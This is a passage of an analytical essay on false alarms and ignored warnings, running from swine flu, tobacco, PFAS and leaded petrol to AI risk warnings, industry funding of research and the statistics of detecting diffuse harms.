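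One of the weaker reasons was a popular theory that major flu epidemics came every eleven years, as they had in 1946, 1957 and 1968. People took this as a sign that one was due in the coming winter, although the pattern pointed to 1979.

One member of the committee, wary of putting foreign material into 200 million people, suggested making the vaccine and storing it until there was a clearer sign of a pandemic. The minutes record no real discussion of his idea. By one account, Sencer and a few others talked it over during a break and decided that distributing the vaccine would take too long. They had some reason to think so, because in 1957 the flu had arrived early, when people had received only about a quarter of the doses.

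Three days after the meeting, the CDC sent the government a memo with four options, none of which was to stockpile the vaccine. It recommended vaccinating everybody, on the grounds that "the Administration can tolerate unnecessary health expenditures better than unnecessary death and illness". This assumes that a false alarm costs only money, which may be true if the vaccine is only made, but injecting it can also harm people. The committee knew of no serious side effects from earlier flu vaccines, but nobody had ever given one to so many people so quickly.

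President Ford announced the programme on 24 March. That year, British researchers gave the virus to six volunteers. Four developed minor symptoms, and the researchers concluded that mass vaccination was unnecessary. The programme's scientists knew of this result and went ahead.

Doctors and nurses vaccinated at least 40 million people, or 45 million in ten weeks according to Sencer and Millar. By mid-December the CDC had received reports of 107 cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disease that can cause paralysis, and six of those patients had died. The government stopped the programme on 16 December, and swine flu did not reappear anywhere in the world that winter. The review *Vaccine Hesitancy* estimates about one extra case of the syndrome per 100,000 people vaccinated, which would mean about 450 among 45 million. The federal government spent over $100 million on the programme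 and another $83 million compensating people who sued, and Sencer lost his job.

Hansen and Tickner think the decision was not obviously wrong, even with hindsight, given what scientists knew and how many people could have died. In *Influenza Pandemics of the 20th Century*, the virologist Edwin Kilbourne, who advised the government in 1976, still defended immediate vaccination over stockpiling. They may be right about producing the vaccine. Vaccinating people before the virus had reappeared is harder to defend, and it caused the injuries. A stockpile might have failed if the flu had spread fast, so we can't be sure it was the better choice. But leaving that option out of the memo was a mistake, even given what was known at the time.

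### Cox's objection

The risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox welcomed the attempt to count false positives but criticised Hansen and his colleagues' method. In *Regulatory False Positives* (2007), he argues that they labelled many highly uncertain risks "real" when nobody had demonstrated any actual or potential harm. He says they sometimes treated regulators' deliberately pessimistic assumptions as measurements. In judging dioxin, for example, they relied on assumptions about how much contaminated soil children swallow. He also says they treated statistical associations, some ambiguous, as causal. According to Cox, such criteria could classify even a nonexistent risk as real, which would explain why the team found so few false positives.

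One entry in their list fits his complaint well. In 1998 Sydney authorities told residents to boil their water after tests seemed to show huge numbers of a parasite in a supply serving three million people. Health officials looked for extra illness and found none, and specialists later disagreed about whether the parasite had been there. Hansen and Tickner list the case as a real risk. They also made at least one error in the other direction by listing BSE and its human form as undecided, although the agency's own 2001 volume had treated BSE as a clear false negative.

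Hansen and his colleagues replied to Cox in the same issue of the journal. In 2013 Hansen and Tickner accepted that other researchers might sort the cases differently, and said they had tried to make their judgements transparent enough for others to repeat. They remained confident that there were few genuine regulatory false positives. Hansen's master's thesis gives the reasons for each classification, so critics can challenge them one at a time.

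The Scientific Alliance, a British advocacy group, attacked the 2013 chapter in an article published by Cambridge Network. It reasonably called "high confidence" a subjective judgement. It also wrongly complained that Hansen and Tickner considered it undecided whether the MMR vaccine is linked to autism. They say clearly that the evidence does not support a link.

The share of false alarms depends more on how one classifies the large groups than on any single case. Hansen and Tickner's four false alarms are 4.5% of the 88 cases. The table below shows how this share changes if the unregulated alarms count as false and if some of the undecided cases turn out to be false too.

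| Treatment of the 32 undecided cases | Regulatory false positives only | Unregulated alarms also counted as false |
|---|---|---|
| **None is false** | 4 of 88 (5%) | 15 of 88 (17%) |
| **Leave them out** | 4 of 56 (7%) | 15 of 56 (27%) |
| **Half are false** | 20 of 88 (23%) | 31 of 88 (35%) |
| **All are false** | 36 of 88 (41%) | 47 of 88 (53%) |

The figures in the right-hand column are too high, because some of the unregulated alarms were justified. One was about the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device that injured thousands of women. But Cox's objection could raise every figure in the table. If a quarter of the 28 risks counted as real were not, the highest figure would rise from 53% to 61%.

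Even the lowest figure doesn't measure the chance that a new precaution will prove needless. Hansen and colleagues concluded that worries about false positives are not a reasonable argument against using the precautionary principle in future. But Hansen and Tickner suggest that there are so few false positives because regulators have long concentrated on avoiding them. If so, regulators who began acting on weaker evidence would make more of these mistakes. Acting on weaker evidence might still be worthwhile, but a count of past mistakes can't show whether it is.

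### The missing denominator

Measuring how often warnings are false requires a list of all warnings, or a fair sample, drawn up before anyone knew how they would turn out. The European Environment Agency instead chose hazards that had turned out to be real, and Hansen and his colleagues started from alarms that critics had already declared false. Making either list longer would not show what proportion of warnings deserve to be believed. Hansen and Tickner's conclusion that false positives are "few and far between as compared to false negatives" therefore goes beyond their evidence.

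The proportion of false alarms also depends on how common real dangers are, so a high proportion may simply mean that most products are safe. Suppose companies launch 1,000 products, of which 20 are dangerous, and scientists warn about 18 of those 20 and 5% of the harmless ones. That makes 18 true warnings and 49 false ones, so 73% are false. If 200 of the products were dangerous and the scientists were just as good at telling dangerous products from harmless ones, they would give 180 true warnings and 40 false ones, and only 18% would be false.

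The sociologist Allan Mazur came closest to having a list of warnings chosen without knowing how they would turn out. His *True Warnings and False Alarms* (2004) assessed 31 health warnings from 1948 to 1971, taken from a collection of public controversies about technology that Edward Lawless published in 1977. Many were still unsettled when Lawless chose them, so he could not have selected them by outcome as later collectors did. Mazur judged 18 of the warnings valid and 13 (42%) mistaken.

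This figure is rough too. Hansen and Tickner took six of their 88 cases from Mazur alone and decided that two of them, mercury in fish and the flavouring monosodium glutamate, were real risks. Counting those two as real would reduce Mazur's share of false alarms to 35%. Lawless included only warnings that had caused a public row, so Lucy Deane's remarks on asbestos dust would not have qualified in 1898. A reviewer for the library magazine *Choice* noted that no comparable study existed of warnings that went unheeded without publicity and later proved true.

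Mazur also looked for early signs that a warning was valid. Warnings from ordinary research at recognised scientific institutions were right more than twice as often as those from officials or campaigners. Warnings that appeared on their own were right more often than those that came amid other scares, while the amount of publicity made no difference. J. W. Anderson, reviewing the book in *Resources*, points out that Rachel Carson's warning about the pesticide DDT, perhaps the most influential, lacked both signs. She was writing as a journalist, for readers who had recently heard about contaminated cranberries and the drug thalidomide. Mazur's signs may help officials decide which warnings to investigate first, but their absence is a poor reason to dismiss a warning.

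### Two alarms about AI

In February 2019 the AI company OpenAI announced GPT-2, a program that could write several paragraphs of fairly convincing prose. The company released only a small version, saying that people might use the full one to produce misleading news, impersonate others or automate spam. Many researchers thought the danger was exaggerated. OpenAI released larger versions over the following months. In November it released the full version and said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

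No government restricted GPT-2, so under Hansen and Tickner's definition this was an unregulated alarm. They exclude cases in which a company voluntarily holds back a product. The warning seems to have been mistaken about GPT-2 itself, since the full release did no serious harm that anyone has identified, but it was right about programs of this kind, because people have used more capable successors for spam, impersonation and propaganda. OpenAI held the product back while it watched for signs of trouble, roughly as the dissenting adviser had proposed for the swine flu vaccine. The precaution had only minor drawbacks, mainly that other researchers had to wait nine months.

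The second alarm concerned deepfakes, realistic fake recordings or images made with AI. Countries with about half the world's population held elections in 2024, and many commentators predicted beforehand that deepfakes would mislead voters on a scale that could disrupt the results. That January, thousands of people in New Hampshire received a phone call in which an imitation of President Biden's voice urged them not to vote in the state's primary. The next month the Federal Communications Commission, which regulates American telephone services, ruled that existing restrictions on automated calls covered AI-generated voices. Several American states passed laws against deceptive election deepfakes.

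Governments had therefore acted, which meets the first condition for a regulatory false positive. The second is not met, because the New Hampshire call shows that regulators restricted a real means of deceiving voters. There is much less evidence for the wider prediction. Nobody has shown that a deepfake decided a national election in 2024, and when the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan examined 78 election deepfakes, they found that half were not meant to deceive. But it is hard to measure what changes a person's vote, and the new rules and public warnings may have deterred some fakes. On current evidence, this case belongs with the unresolved ones.

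Hansen and Tickner counted the swine flu alarm as false because the epidemic did not come when experts expected it, even though a similar virus might have caused one later. A critic could object that they did not give swine flu the same benefit of the doubt, but doctors could test for swine flu and establish that it was absent, while no equivalent test exists for the influence of a deepfake. Adding the two AI alarms to the list would make 90 cases, still with only four regulatory false positives, although many people would call both AI alarms false.

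## Company archives and manufactured doubt

Hansen and Tickner sorted the alarms they studied by the published evidence, which works well only if the people who know most about a hazard publish what they know. Those people often work for the company that makes the product. Some companies have kept such knowledge to themselves, or spread doubts that their own scientists did not share. Outsiders have usually found out only when someone leaked the company's files or a court forced the company to release them.

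Manufactured doubt is uncertainty that an interested party creates or exaggerates on purpose. That purpose is very hard to prove from a company's public statements, which can't show whether its managers believed them. With the company's internal files, a historian can compare a press release with a laboratory report from the same year.

The largest collection of this kind began with a leak. In 1994 somebody copied a few thousand pages from the cigarette maker Brown & Williamson, and some of them reached Stanton Glantz, a professor at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF). He gave them to the UCSF Library. According to the library, the company sued to have them removed and lost. In 1998 the tobacco companies settled with American states that had sued them over the cost of treating smokers, and had to make public the documents they had handed over in those cases. The library's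 archive began in 2002 with about 40 million pages.

### Tobacco

By 1953 doctors had published several studies linking smoking with lung cancer. That year Claude Teague, a chemist at the cigarette company R. J. Reynolds, reviewed 78 papers and concluded that the clinical studies tended to confirm the link for heavy, long-term smokers. On 15 December the heads of all but one of the major American cigarette companies met at the Plaza Hotel in New York because they feared for the industry's survival. PBS's *A Council of War* describes how they set up the Tobacco Industry Research Committee with help from the public relations firm Hill & Knowlton. A paper from that year in the firm's files reads: "There is only one problem—confidence, and how to establish it".

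Three weeks later the companies ran the Tobacco Industry Research Committee's *A Frank Statement To Cigarette Smokers* as a full-page advertisement in 448 newspapers. The statement said that cancer researchers did not regard recent experiments on mice as conclusive. The companies also promised to pay for research into smoking and to put people's health above every other business consideration.

Some of this doubt may have been honest at first. Edwin Jacobs, a lawyer for the industry, later said that many of its officials in 1953 expected the claims about lung cancer to prove false, and Teague's review doesn't show what the chief executives thought. But this defence gets weaker with each year's documents. In 1958 a scientist from British American Tobacco visited experts in the United States and Canada, inside and outside the industry, and reported that all but one believed smoking caused lung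 cancer. In July 1963 Brown & Williamson's chief lawyer, Addison Yeaman, assessed the likely damage from a forthcoming report on smoking by the Surgeon General, the government's leading spokesman on public health. PBS's *Addison Yeaman Memo* presents his assessment as evidence that top executives knew of the dangers by then.

The companies had also promised research, but their committee avoided the research that mattered most. Its scientific director, Clarence Little, testified in 1960 that it had sponsored no population studies. He said it had not studied tobacco smoke either, because nobody had proved that smoke caused cancer. In a 1989 survey, only one in six of the scientists the committee funded said their work had anything to do with smoking and health.

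The best-known line in the archive, "Doubt is our product", comes from a nine-page proposal written at Brown & Williamson in 1969. Nobody knows for certain who wrote it, though people often attribute it to a tobacco executive. SourceWatch's *Smoking and Health Proposal* suggests that it may have come from the marketing staff. The proposal was for cigarette advertisements with added text defending smoking, meant to create doubt that would compete with the "body of fact" in the public's mind. But it also describes controversy as a chance to present the "real facts", and an accompanying list of aims calls the link with cancer a "false conviction". The proposal is therefore good evidence of a plan to create controversy, but poor evidence of a private belief that smoking was deadly. The scientists' reports are much better evidence of that belief.

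Fred Panzer, a vice-president of the industry's lobbying body, was more explicit in 1972, writing that for nearly twenty years the strategy had included "creating doubt about the health charge without actually denying it". Philip Morris did not publicly acknowledge the medical consensus until October 1999, 46 years after Teague's review. In 2006 a federal judge ruled that the leading companies had misled the public for years.

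Anyone could read the published studies linking smoking to cancer, but the tobacco companies kept secret how far their own scientists agreed with those findings.

### PFAS

The tobacco companies needed to create doubt because the evidence against them was public, but the makers of PFAS could stay silent for much longer. PFAS are a family of thousands of fluorine compounds that repel oil and water, and manufacturers have used them in non-stick pans, treated fabrics and firefighting foam. They break down extremely slowly in the environment and in people's bodies.

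*The Devil they Knew* (Gaber, Bero and Woodruff, 2023) examines 39 documents from 1961 to 2006, mostly about DuPont, which made Teflon, and 3M, which made Scotchgard. The lawyer Robert Bilott had obtained the documents while suing DuPont. The researchers also searched the medical literature to see what outsiders could have known at the time.

In 1961 a DuPont toxicologist, Dorothy Hood, reported that compounds used in making Teflon enlarged rats' livers even at low doses, and advised handling them "with extreme care". By 1970 DuPont's laboratory had found that C8, now usually called PFOA, was highly toxic when inhaled. In 1979 the laboratory reported that two dogs had died two days after swallowing a single dose of a closely related salt.

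DuPont also asked its workers about their pregnancies. Two of the eight pregnancies in the period it was interested in had produced babies with eye defects, and one of those babies also had a single nostril. About 3% of American babies have a major birth defect, so chance alone would produce two or more among eight only about 2% of the time. Two births don't prove that C8 caused the defects, but together with a 1981 3M study that attributed eye changes in rat fetuses to C8, they gave reasonable grounds for suspicion.

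DuPont moved women away from C8 and told employees that it knew of no evidence that the chemical had caused birth defects at the company. That may have been literally true, since nobody had established what caused the two cases of birth defects, but the company did not mention those cases. In effect, DuPont required much stronger evidence to tell its workers about a possible harm than to act on it.

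| Finding | Inside the companies | In public |
|---|---|---|
| **Smoking and lung cancer** | 1953 (Teague's review) | Studies from 1950; Philip Morris acknowledges the consensus in 1999 |
| **PFAS and liver damage in animals** | 1961 | 1980s |
| **C8 and birth defects in people** | 1981 (two cases) | More than 30 years later |
| **C8 and testicular tumours** | 1990 (in rats) | 2011 (cancer in people) |

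Gaber and colleagues write that the companies knew the chemicals were toxic forty years before the public health community did. This overstates the gap, because it compares a laboratory finding from 1970 with a conclusion about human disease from 2011. If we compare only animal studies, the companies were about twenty years ahead on liver damage. 3M also published some of its findings. In 1980 its medical director reported in a paper that workers had the chemicals in their blood, though he saw no ill effects that he could attribute to them.

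Twenty years is still a long time to withhold such results, and American law requires companies to report substantial risks from their chemicals. In 2004 the Environmental Protection Agency took action against DuPont for failing to do so. The company settled for about $16 million, less than 2% of what it earned from C8 in a year.

Gaber and colleagues searched 39 documents, collected by a lawyer opposing DuPont and 3M, for six tactics that other industries had used. They found that the companies had mainly suppressed unfavourable results, and saw no sign in these documents that they had paid for favourable ones. The documents are not a fair sample of what people at two large companies thought, and others may be missing because executives disliked them. At least one of the 39 records someone's wish to have it destroyed. Archives like these also come from companies that somebody had reason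 to sue, so they can't show how often companies in general manufacture doubt or hide results.

### A catalogue of tactics

Many people know of the tobacco strategy from *Merchants of Doubt* (2010), in which the historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway traced how a handful of scientists cast doubt on evidence about issues from tobacco smoke to global warming. *Social Studies of Science and denialism*, among other works, now describes a tobacco "playbook" that other industries have adopted.

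Goldberg and Vandenberg (2021), in *The science of spin*, tried to write that playbook down. They compared the tobacco industry with four other groups:

- coal companies, whose miners were suffering from black lung disease;
- the sugar industry, which shifted the blame for chronic disease to dietary fat;
- Syngenta, which attacked a critic of its weedkiller atrazine;
- the Marshall Institute, a think tank that played down global warming, and scientists associated with it.

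One study drew on books, articles and legal documents to list 28 tactics for manufacturing doubt and record which of five groups had used or planned each one. All five attacked the design of unwelcome studies, recruited reputable supporters, misrepresented data, used exaggerated or absolute language, and influenced governments. Four suppressed incriminating information.

Goldberg and Vandenberg think the five shared tactics are the most effective and the strongest sign of manufactured doubt. Their comparison can't establish either point, because they did not measure how well any tactic worked and chose only groups already known for manufacturing doubt. Honest critics also attack weak studies, look for respected allies and lobby governments. Cox did nothing improper when he attacked the design of a study by objecting to the count of false alarms. Of the five shared tactics, only misrepresenting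 data is dishonest in itself.

The two researchers accept much of this. They warn that a one-sided conference or a logical fallacy proves little, and that suppressing information should count for more. Their list is useful for deciding where to look, but finding several of the tactics in use does not settle whether the doubt is sincere.

### Telling manufactured doubt from honest doubt

A better test is to look for behavior that an honest doubter would have no reason for. This means checking whether doubters' private beliefs match their public statements, who pays them, whether they disclose the money and their results, and whether they help or hinder the study that would settle the matter.

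Funding is a weak guide to whether a company is manufacturing doubt. Turner Brothers commissioned the study in which Doll linked asbestos with lung cancer, and most of the scientists the tobacco industry funded believed that smoking caused serious disease. How a company handles unwelcome results is more revealing. In 1962 a chemist at R. J. Reynolds wrote that much of the company's data on cigarette smoke remained unpublished because it concerned substances that could be patented or that caused or promoted cancer.

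A gap between what a company believed privately and what it said publicly is the most direct evidence of dishonesty, but it often comes to light decades late. It can also be hard to say what a company believed. If a chemist's alarming memo never reached the board, the directors may have been ignorant rather than dishonest. The case against DuPont is stronger because managers changed who could work with C8 and then wrote to employees about it.

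While a dispute is going on, it is more useful to ask whether the doubters are helping with the study that could settle it, because outsiders can often see the answer. Someone who sincerely thinks a product is safe should expect a good study to vindicate it. The asbestos manufacturer that refused to show Irving Selikoff its records did not act as if it expected this. DuPont's handling of its liver tests is another example. In 1978 its doctor found that raised liver enzymes were nearly four times as common among workers near Teflon as among other workers. The company had two laboratories repeat the tests, and they found similar trends but defined a normal result differently. DuPont chose the more permissive definition and reported no conclusive evidence of a problem.

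A company may have innocent reasons for refusing to cooperate, such as patients' privacy, cost or genuine trade secrets. It can still offer another way to answer the question, for instance by letting an independent laboratory work under a confidentiality agreement.

The main objection to the term "manufactured doubt" is that people can use it to dismiss sincere critics. Scientists are supposed to doubt one another's results, and someone accused of serving an industry has to defend their motives as well as their argument. Honest people also repeat manufactured claims without knowing where they came from, as Goldberg and Vandenberg point out. Technology companies can dismiss their own critics in the same way. When the non-profit Campaign for Accountability criticised Google, the company questioned the work because the group was funded by Oracle, which had an interest in hurting Google. Oracle's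 funding was a good reason to check the claims, but it did not show that they were false.

The same questions apply to people who give warnings. Goldberg and Vandenberg mention Andrew Wakefield, the doctor who raised the false alarm about the MMR vaccine. He had patented diagnostic tests and intended to profit from the fear of vaccines. His motives did not prove his claim false, and researchers would have had to test it even if he had owned no patents.

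### Technology companies and research

The Google and Oracle example comes from *The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2020), the fullest attempt to compare the technology industry with the tobacco industry. The title refers to Project Whitecoat, in which Philip Morris secretly looked for European scientists who might speak against rules on second-hand smoke. Abdalla and Abdalla argue that funding universities can serve the same four purposes for technology companies as it did for tobacco companies: looking socially responsible, influencing universities' decisions, steering scientists' questions and finding sympathetic academics.

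"The Grey Hoodie Project" argues largely by drawing parallels between tobacco and technology companies. It compares the tobacco industry's 1954 advertisement with Mark Zuckerberg's admission to Congress that Facebook had not done enough to prevent abuse. It also compares the tobacco research committee with the Partnership on AI, which Google, Facebook, Microsoft and others founded in 2016 to work out good practice. Access Now, a human rights organisation, left the partnership because it saw no sign that membership had changed the companies' attitudes.

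They also examined the careers of 267 computer science professors at four leading universities. Of the 149 whose funding they could establish, 77 (52%) had received grants or awards from large technology companies. Among those who had published on the ethics of AI, 19 out of 33 (58%) had received such funding. Including student fellowships, internships and past jobs raises the number to 32 out of 33.

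Industry money is common, but there is little sign that companies single out ethicists, since Abdalla and Abdalla's tables give the same 58% for direct funding among AI professors in general. Abdalla and Abdalla could not find funding information for many of the professors, and they did not test whether the money had changed anybody's conclusions. They say they can't prove an intention to influence academics, because no lawsuit had produced the necessary documents, but they think funding distorts research whether or not anyone intends it to.

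The closest known AI equivalent to an internal tobacco memo is a set of leaked documents in which Google told its scientists to "strike a positive tone" in their research and to consult its policy and public relations teams on certain topics. These instructions are a good reason to read Google's papers on those topics with care, but they do not show that Google privately believed in a danger it publicly denied.

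*Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues, 2026) examined whether scientists disclose their links with the industry. It searched 295 papers in *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and related journals for authors who had recently worked for, collaborated with or taken money from Meta, X, Google or Microsoft. It found that 49% of the papers had at least one such author, but only 20% gave readers any way to tell. Among the 227 papers whose authors declared no competing interests, 42% had such links.

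This definition is broad, since writing a paper with a company's employee counts as a link with industry. The evidence also concerns social media, although several of the companies are leading developers of AI too. Links with industry were unusually common in research on why people share misinformation and unusually rare in research on how the platforms work.

An earlier paper by the same four researchers, *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (2025), compares this with a tobacco tactic that it calls "industrial distraction". Tobacco companies promoted research into the link between asbestos and lung cancer. The link was real and important, but the research drew attention away from cigarettes. A true warning about one product can therefore help to protect another. It is less clear whether technology companies have done this. Bak-Coleman and colleagues accept that they can't show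 that industry money caused the pattern, and scientists who want to study users may simply need company data more.

*Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) reports that AI papers funded by large technology companies are becoming more numerous and influential, and are more insular in what they cite. These findings show who is shaping the field, but not whether anyone is hiding a hazard.

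### Comments to regulators

Companies can also try to influence regulators directly. One fear is "information capture", in which companies submit so much technical material that officials come to depend on it. American agencies usually have to invite public comments before making a rule, so researchers can check who submits what.

Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, collected 13,698 comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI. They excluded short, duplicate and unreadable comments and used a language model to extract the sources cited in the remaining 2,664. For comments of equal length, universities, government bodies, and civil society organisations such as campaigning groups each cited more than twice as many sources as businesses did. Trade associations cited 1.7 times as many as businesses, and only individuals cited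 fewer than businesses. The gap was widest for research papers, which universities cited about eight times as often as businesses did.

Businesses, like most other kinds of organisation, cited their own work. Of the 779 commenters, 38 accounted for 55% of these citations. Thirteen of the 38 were civil society groups and ten were businesses.

Tran and colleagues found little sign that companies can capture regulators through comments alone. That seems right if capture means overwhelming officials with evidence. But the finding is weaker evidence against manufactured doubt, which doesn't require many citations. In 1954 the tobacco companies needed to say little more than that experts were not convinced.

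The quality of the sources may matter more than their number. Tran and colleagues cite an earlier study of comments on American tobacco rules, in which opponents relied more than supporters on sources that lacked peer review or had conflicts of interest. Their own count does not show how commenters used each source. They also could not test whether comments affected the rules, because many of the proposals have not led to rules. The figure for trade associations suggests that some companies leave it to these associations to supply detailed evidence. Tran and colleagues think companies have an enormous advantage in other channels, including lobbying, the press and testimony to Congress. They also suspect that some companies call for "evidence-based" policy to delay regulation, given how little evidence the companies supply.

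### Companies that warn about their own products

The main difference between AI companies and tobacco companies is that AI companies publicise some of the dangers of their products. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which California's governor requested, discusses this alongside the history of tobacco and oil. In one of its examples, an adviser told an American Petroleum Institute task force that climate change could "bring world economic growth to a halt". Six months later, in 1980, the institute published a booklet that played down the risk. Bommasani and colleagues say they are not suggesting that AI companies share the motives of the oil and tobacco companies.

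They have good reasons for this caution. In April 2025 OpenAI reported that its models were close to being able to help novices create known biological threats. Google reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had passed the company's early warning threshold for help with serious cyberattacks. In May Anthropic added safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model needed them. The tobacco companies published nothing like this in 1954, although their scientists could have supplied the information.

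Some critics call such warnings self-serving. A company that describes its product as dangerous also makes it sound powerful, and may gain influence over the rules. Tran and colleagues cite Yew and Judge (2025), who argue that technical claims about AI safety can steer governments towards voluntary standards that favour AI companies. The tobacco archive gives some reason to worry about voluntary standards. *Why addressing conflicts of interest is essential to progress* describes a 1989 planning document, written for a large British-based tobacco company, which shows the industry knew its voluntary agreements did not work. Tobacco companies promoted them anyway, partly to keep governments from passing effective laws.

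A self-serving warning can still be true. The insurers who refused to cover asbestos workers in 1918 were protecting their profits, and they were right about the danger. Dismissing an AI company's warning because the company might benefit from it would repeat Google's mistake about Oracle.

A better question is whether outsiders can check the warning, and the companies' record on this is less reassuring. Abdalla and Abdalla point out that critical research is nearly impossible without access to systems that companies protect as trade secrets, so even sceptical academics may have to depend on those companies. A company that publishes its own test results also decides which tests to run and which results to leave out. Bommasani and colleagues therefore recommend independent assessments, along with legal protection for outside testers and for employees who report problems.

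## Population studies of harms spread over many people

An outside tester can find out how an AI system answers a dangerous question, but finding out whether its users are in worse health a year later requires studying the users. If the harm is diffuse, meaning too thinly spread for any single case to show it, the study has to include a great many of them. Montague Murray could see that something unusual was wrong with his patient's lungs, but a doctor with a depressed patient sees depressed people every week and can't tell which of them would have stayed well without some new technology.

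Warnings about harm spread over many people are easy to discount because studies of ordinary size can't detect the harm, and because even when researchers do detect it, very few of the victims have enough at stake to demand action.

### The arithmetic of a small increase

Suppose that 100 people in every 100,000 develop some illness each year, and that a new technology raises this to 110 among its users. Researchers want to compare users with non-users. They use the conventional 5% significance level and want an 80% chance of finding a real difference. The number of people they need in each group is

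n = (1.96 + 0.842)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two rates, 0.0010 and 0.0011. The figures 1.96 and 0.842 come from the normal curve and correspond to the 5% and the 80%. The answer is about 1.65 million people in each group, followed for a year. Yet if a billion people use the technology, the same increase means 100,000 extra cases every year.

A lot depends on how common the illness was to begin with. Each row of this table adds ten cases per 100,000 people.

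| Yearly cases per 100,000 without the technology | With it | People needed in each group | Extra cases among a billion users |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 | About 94,000 | 100,000 |
| 100 | 110 | About 1.65 million | 100,000 |
| 1,000 | 1,010 | About 15.6 million | 100,000 |

The formula is only approximate in the first row, where so few non-users fall ill, but the pattern is right. In 1971, doctors in Boston were able to link the hormone DES to a rare vaginal cancer after seeing only eight patients, because young women almost never got that cancer. They could not have noticed eight extra cases of a common illness such as depression.

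Researchers who followed 10,000 users and 10,000 non-users could expect 11 cases of the imaginary illness among users and 10 among non-users, and would very probably report no significant difference. Their report would be accurate, but taking it as evidence of safety would repeat the mistake officials made about asbestos.

### Who has a reason to act

Suppose a product does $5 of harm a year to each of 100 million people, and its maker could prevent this for $100 million. The total harm is $500 million a year, five times the cost of preventing it. But few people would give up an afternoon to save $5, while the company can afford full-time lobbyists.

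The economist Mancur Olson explained the problem in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). People who join a campaign for cleaner air put in their own effort but get only a tiny share of the benefit, which they would have got even if they had stayed at home. A small group whose members each have a lot to lose is therefore much easier to organise than a large group with more to lose in total.

In *The Politics of Regulation* (1980), the political scientist James Q. Wilson classified policies by whether their costs and benefits fall on a few people or on many. When a policy benefits a few firms at a small cost to everyone else, he expected "client politics", in which the firms deal quietly with officials and usually get what they want. A rule against a diffuse harm gives many people a small benefit and imposes large costs on a few firms. Wilson thought such rules could still pass, but that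 they usually needed a skilled campaigner who could use a scandal or a crisis to rouse the public. A purely diffuse harm can't produce a scandal because it has no visible victims.

### Leaded petrol, 1921 to 1996

In December 1921 Thomas Midgley, an engineer at General Motors, discovered that a little tetraethyl lead stopped car engines from knocking, or burning fuel unevenly. Drivers could buy leaded petrol from 1923. Doctors had known for centuries that lead was poisonous, and the additive's first victims were easy to see. In October 1924 five men died at a Standard Oil plant in New Jersey, some after violent hallucinations, and dozens of their colleagues fell ill. More workers died in Ohio and at a DuPont plant in New Jersey. New York and several other places banned the fuel, and in May 1925 the manufacturers suspended sales while the Surgeon General held a conference.

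Yandell Henderson, a Yale physiologist, worried more about the streets than the factories. He predicted that poisoning from exhaust fumes would develop "so insidiously" that nearly everyone would be using leaded petrol before the public or the government noticed. Robert Kehoe, the medical adviser to the companies selling the additive, answered that the companies would withdraw it if anybody could show an actual danger, but should not abandon something so useful because of opinions.

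Kehoe's rule required critics to show harm first, but the existing studies could not have detected the harm they were asked to show. A committee appointed by the Surgeon General examined 252 drivers and garage workers over several months. It found no clear cases of poisoning from the fuel, and in 1926 reported that there were no good grounds for a ban. It also warned that lead might build up slowly and cause less obvious disease, and asked for public money to continue the research, which the government never provided. For the next forty years, most of the research came from Kehoe's laboratory in Cincinnati, which the makers of leaded petrol funded.

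Kehoe found lead in everyone he tested, including villagers in Mexico who lived far from heavy traffic, and concluded that the body could cope with such amounts. But the villagers ate from lead-glazed pottery. The geochemist Clair Patterson had learned how far lead contamination had spread while measuring the age of the Earth. In 1965 he objected that Kehoe had mistaken common levels of lead for natural ones, and estimated that Americans carried about a hundred times the natural amount.

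When everyone is exposed, even a very large study has no unexposed people to compare them with. The epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose pointed out that if everyone smoked twenty cigarettes a day, researchers would conclude that lung cancer was a genetic disease.

Herbert Needleman, a psychiatrist in Boston, got round this by comparing children who had taken in more lead with those who had taken in less. His team measured lead in baby teeth, which store it for years, because blood shows only recent exposure. They asked schoolchildren in two towns near Boston for their teeth, and 2,335 of 3,329 supplied them. The researchers then tested 58 children with the most lead and 100 with the least, none of whom had symptoms of poisoning. In 1979 they reported that the high-lead group had an average IQ of 102.1 and the low-lead group 106.6, after allowing for the parents' IQ, education and social class. Teachers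 had also rated 2,146 of the children without knowing their lead levels, and described those with more lead as more distractible and disorganised.

Nobody could see a loss of 4.5 IQ points in an individual child. But if the average IQ falls from 100 to 95.5, the share of children below 70, a common threshold for intellectual disability, rises from 2.3% to about 4.5%. Needleman could detect the difference with so few children because he measured every child's IQ. By the usual formulas, detecting a difference of that size takes about 170 children in each group, while a study that only counted children below 70 would need more than 1,000.

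The psychologist Claire Ernhart, who had received research money from the lead industry, raised ordinary scientific objections to Needleman's work, arguing that he had excluded too many children and not allowed properly for poverty. In 1983 a panel convened by the Environmental Protection Agency concluded that his results neither proved nor disproved an effect, though the agency accepted them after he reanalysed his data. In 1991 Ernhart and another psychologist, Sandra Scarr, accused him of scientific misconduct. Both had been expert witnesses for the lead companies in a pollution case. Investigators from his university and the federal government found errors in his work but no misconduct. By 2005 researchers had combined seven studies that followed 1,333 children and found that IQ fell even at levels of lead that officials had considered acceptable.

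Lead was first taken out of American petrol to protect catalytic converters, rather than because of health research. Car makers needed the converters to meet new smog limits in 1975, and lead ruins them, so the EPA made larger petrol stations sell unleaded fuel from July 1974. General Motors, which had introduced the additive, now had its own reason to get rid of it. This fits the arguments of Olson and Wilson well, because the victims gained a powerful ally whose interests were as concentrated as those of the lead companies.

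The EPA had also ordered a gradual reduction of lead in petrol on health grounds in 1973, and in 1976 it won a court case against manufacturers who objected that nobody had proved harm. Much stronger evidence then came from a national health survey, which found that the average American's blood lead fell by 37% between 1976 and 1980, closely matching the decline in the amount of lead sold in petrol. The agency cut the amount of lead permitted in petrol by about 90% in 1985, and the United States banned leaded petrol for road vehicles from 1996. Algeria, the last country to sell it, stopped in 2021.

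Henderson could not have proved in 1925 that exhaust fumes would damage children's minds, and an immediate permanent ban may have been too much to ask. But the government discounted his warning by not doing the research its own committee had said was needed.

### Chatbots and delusions

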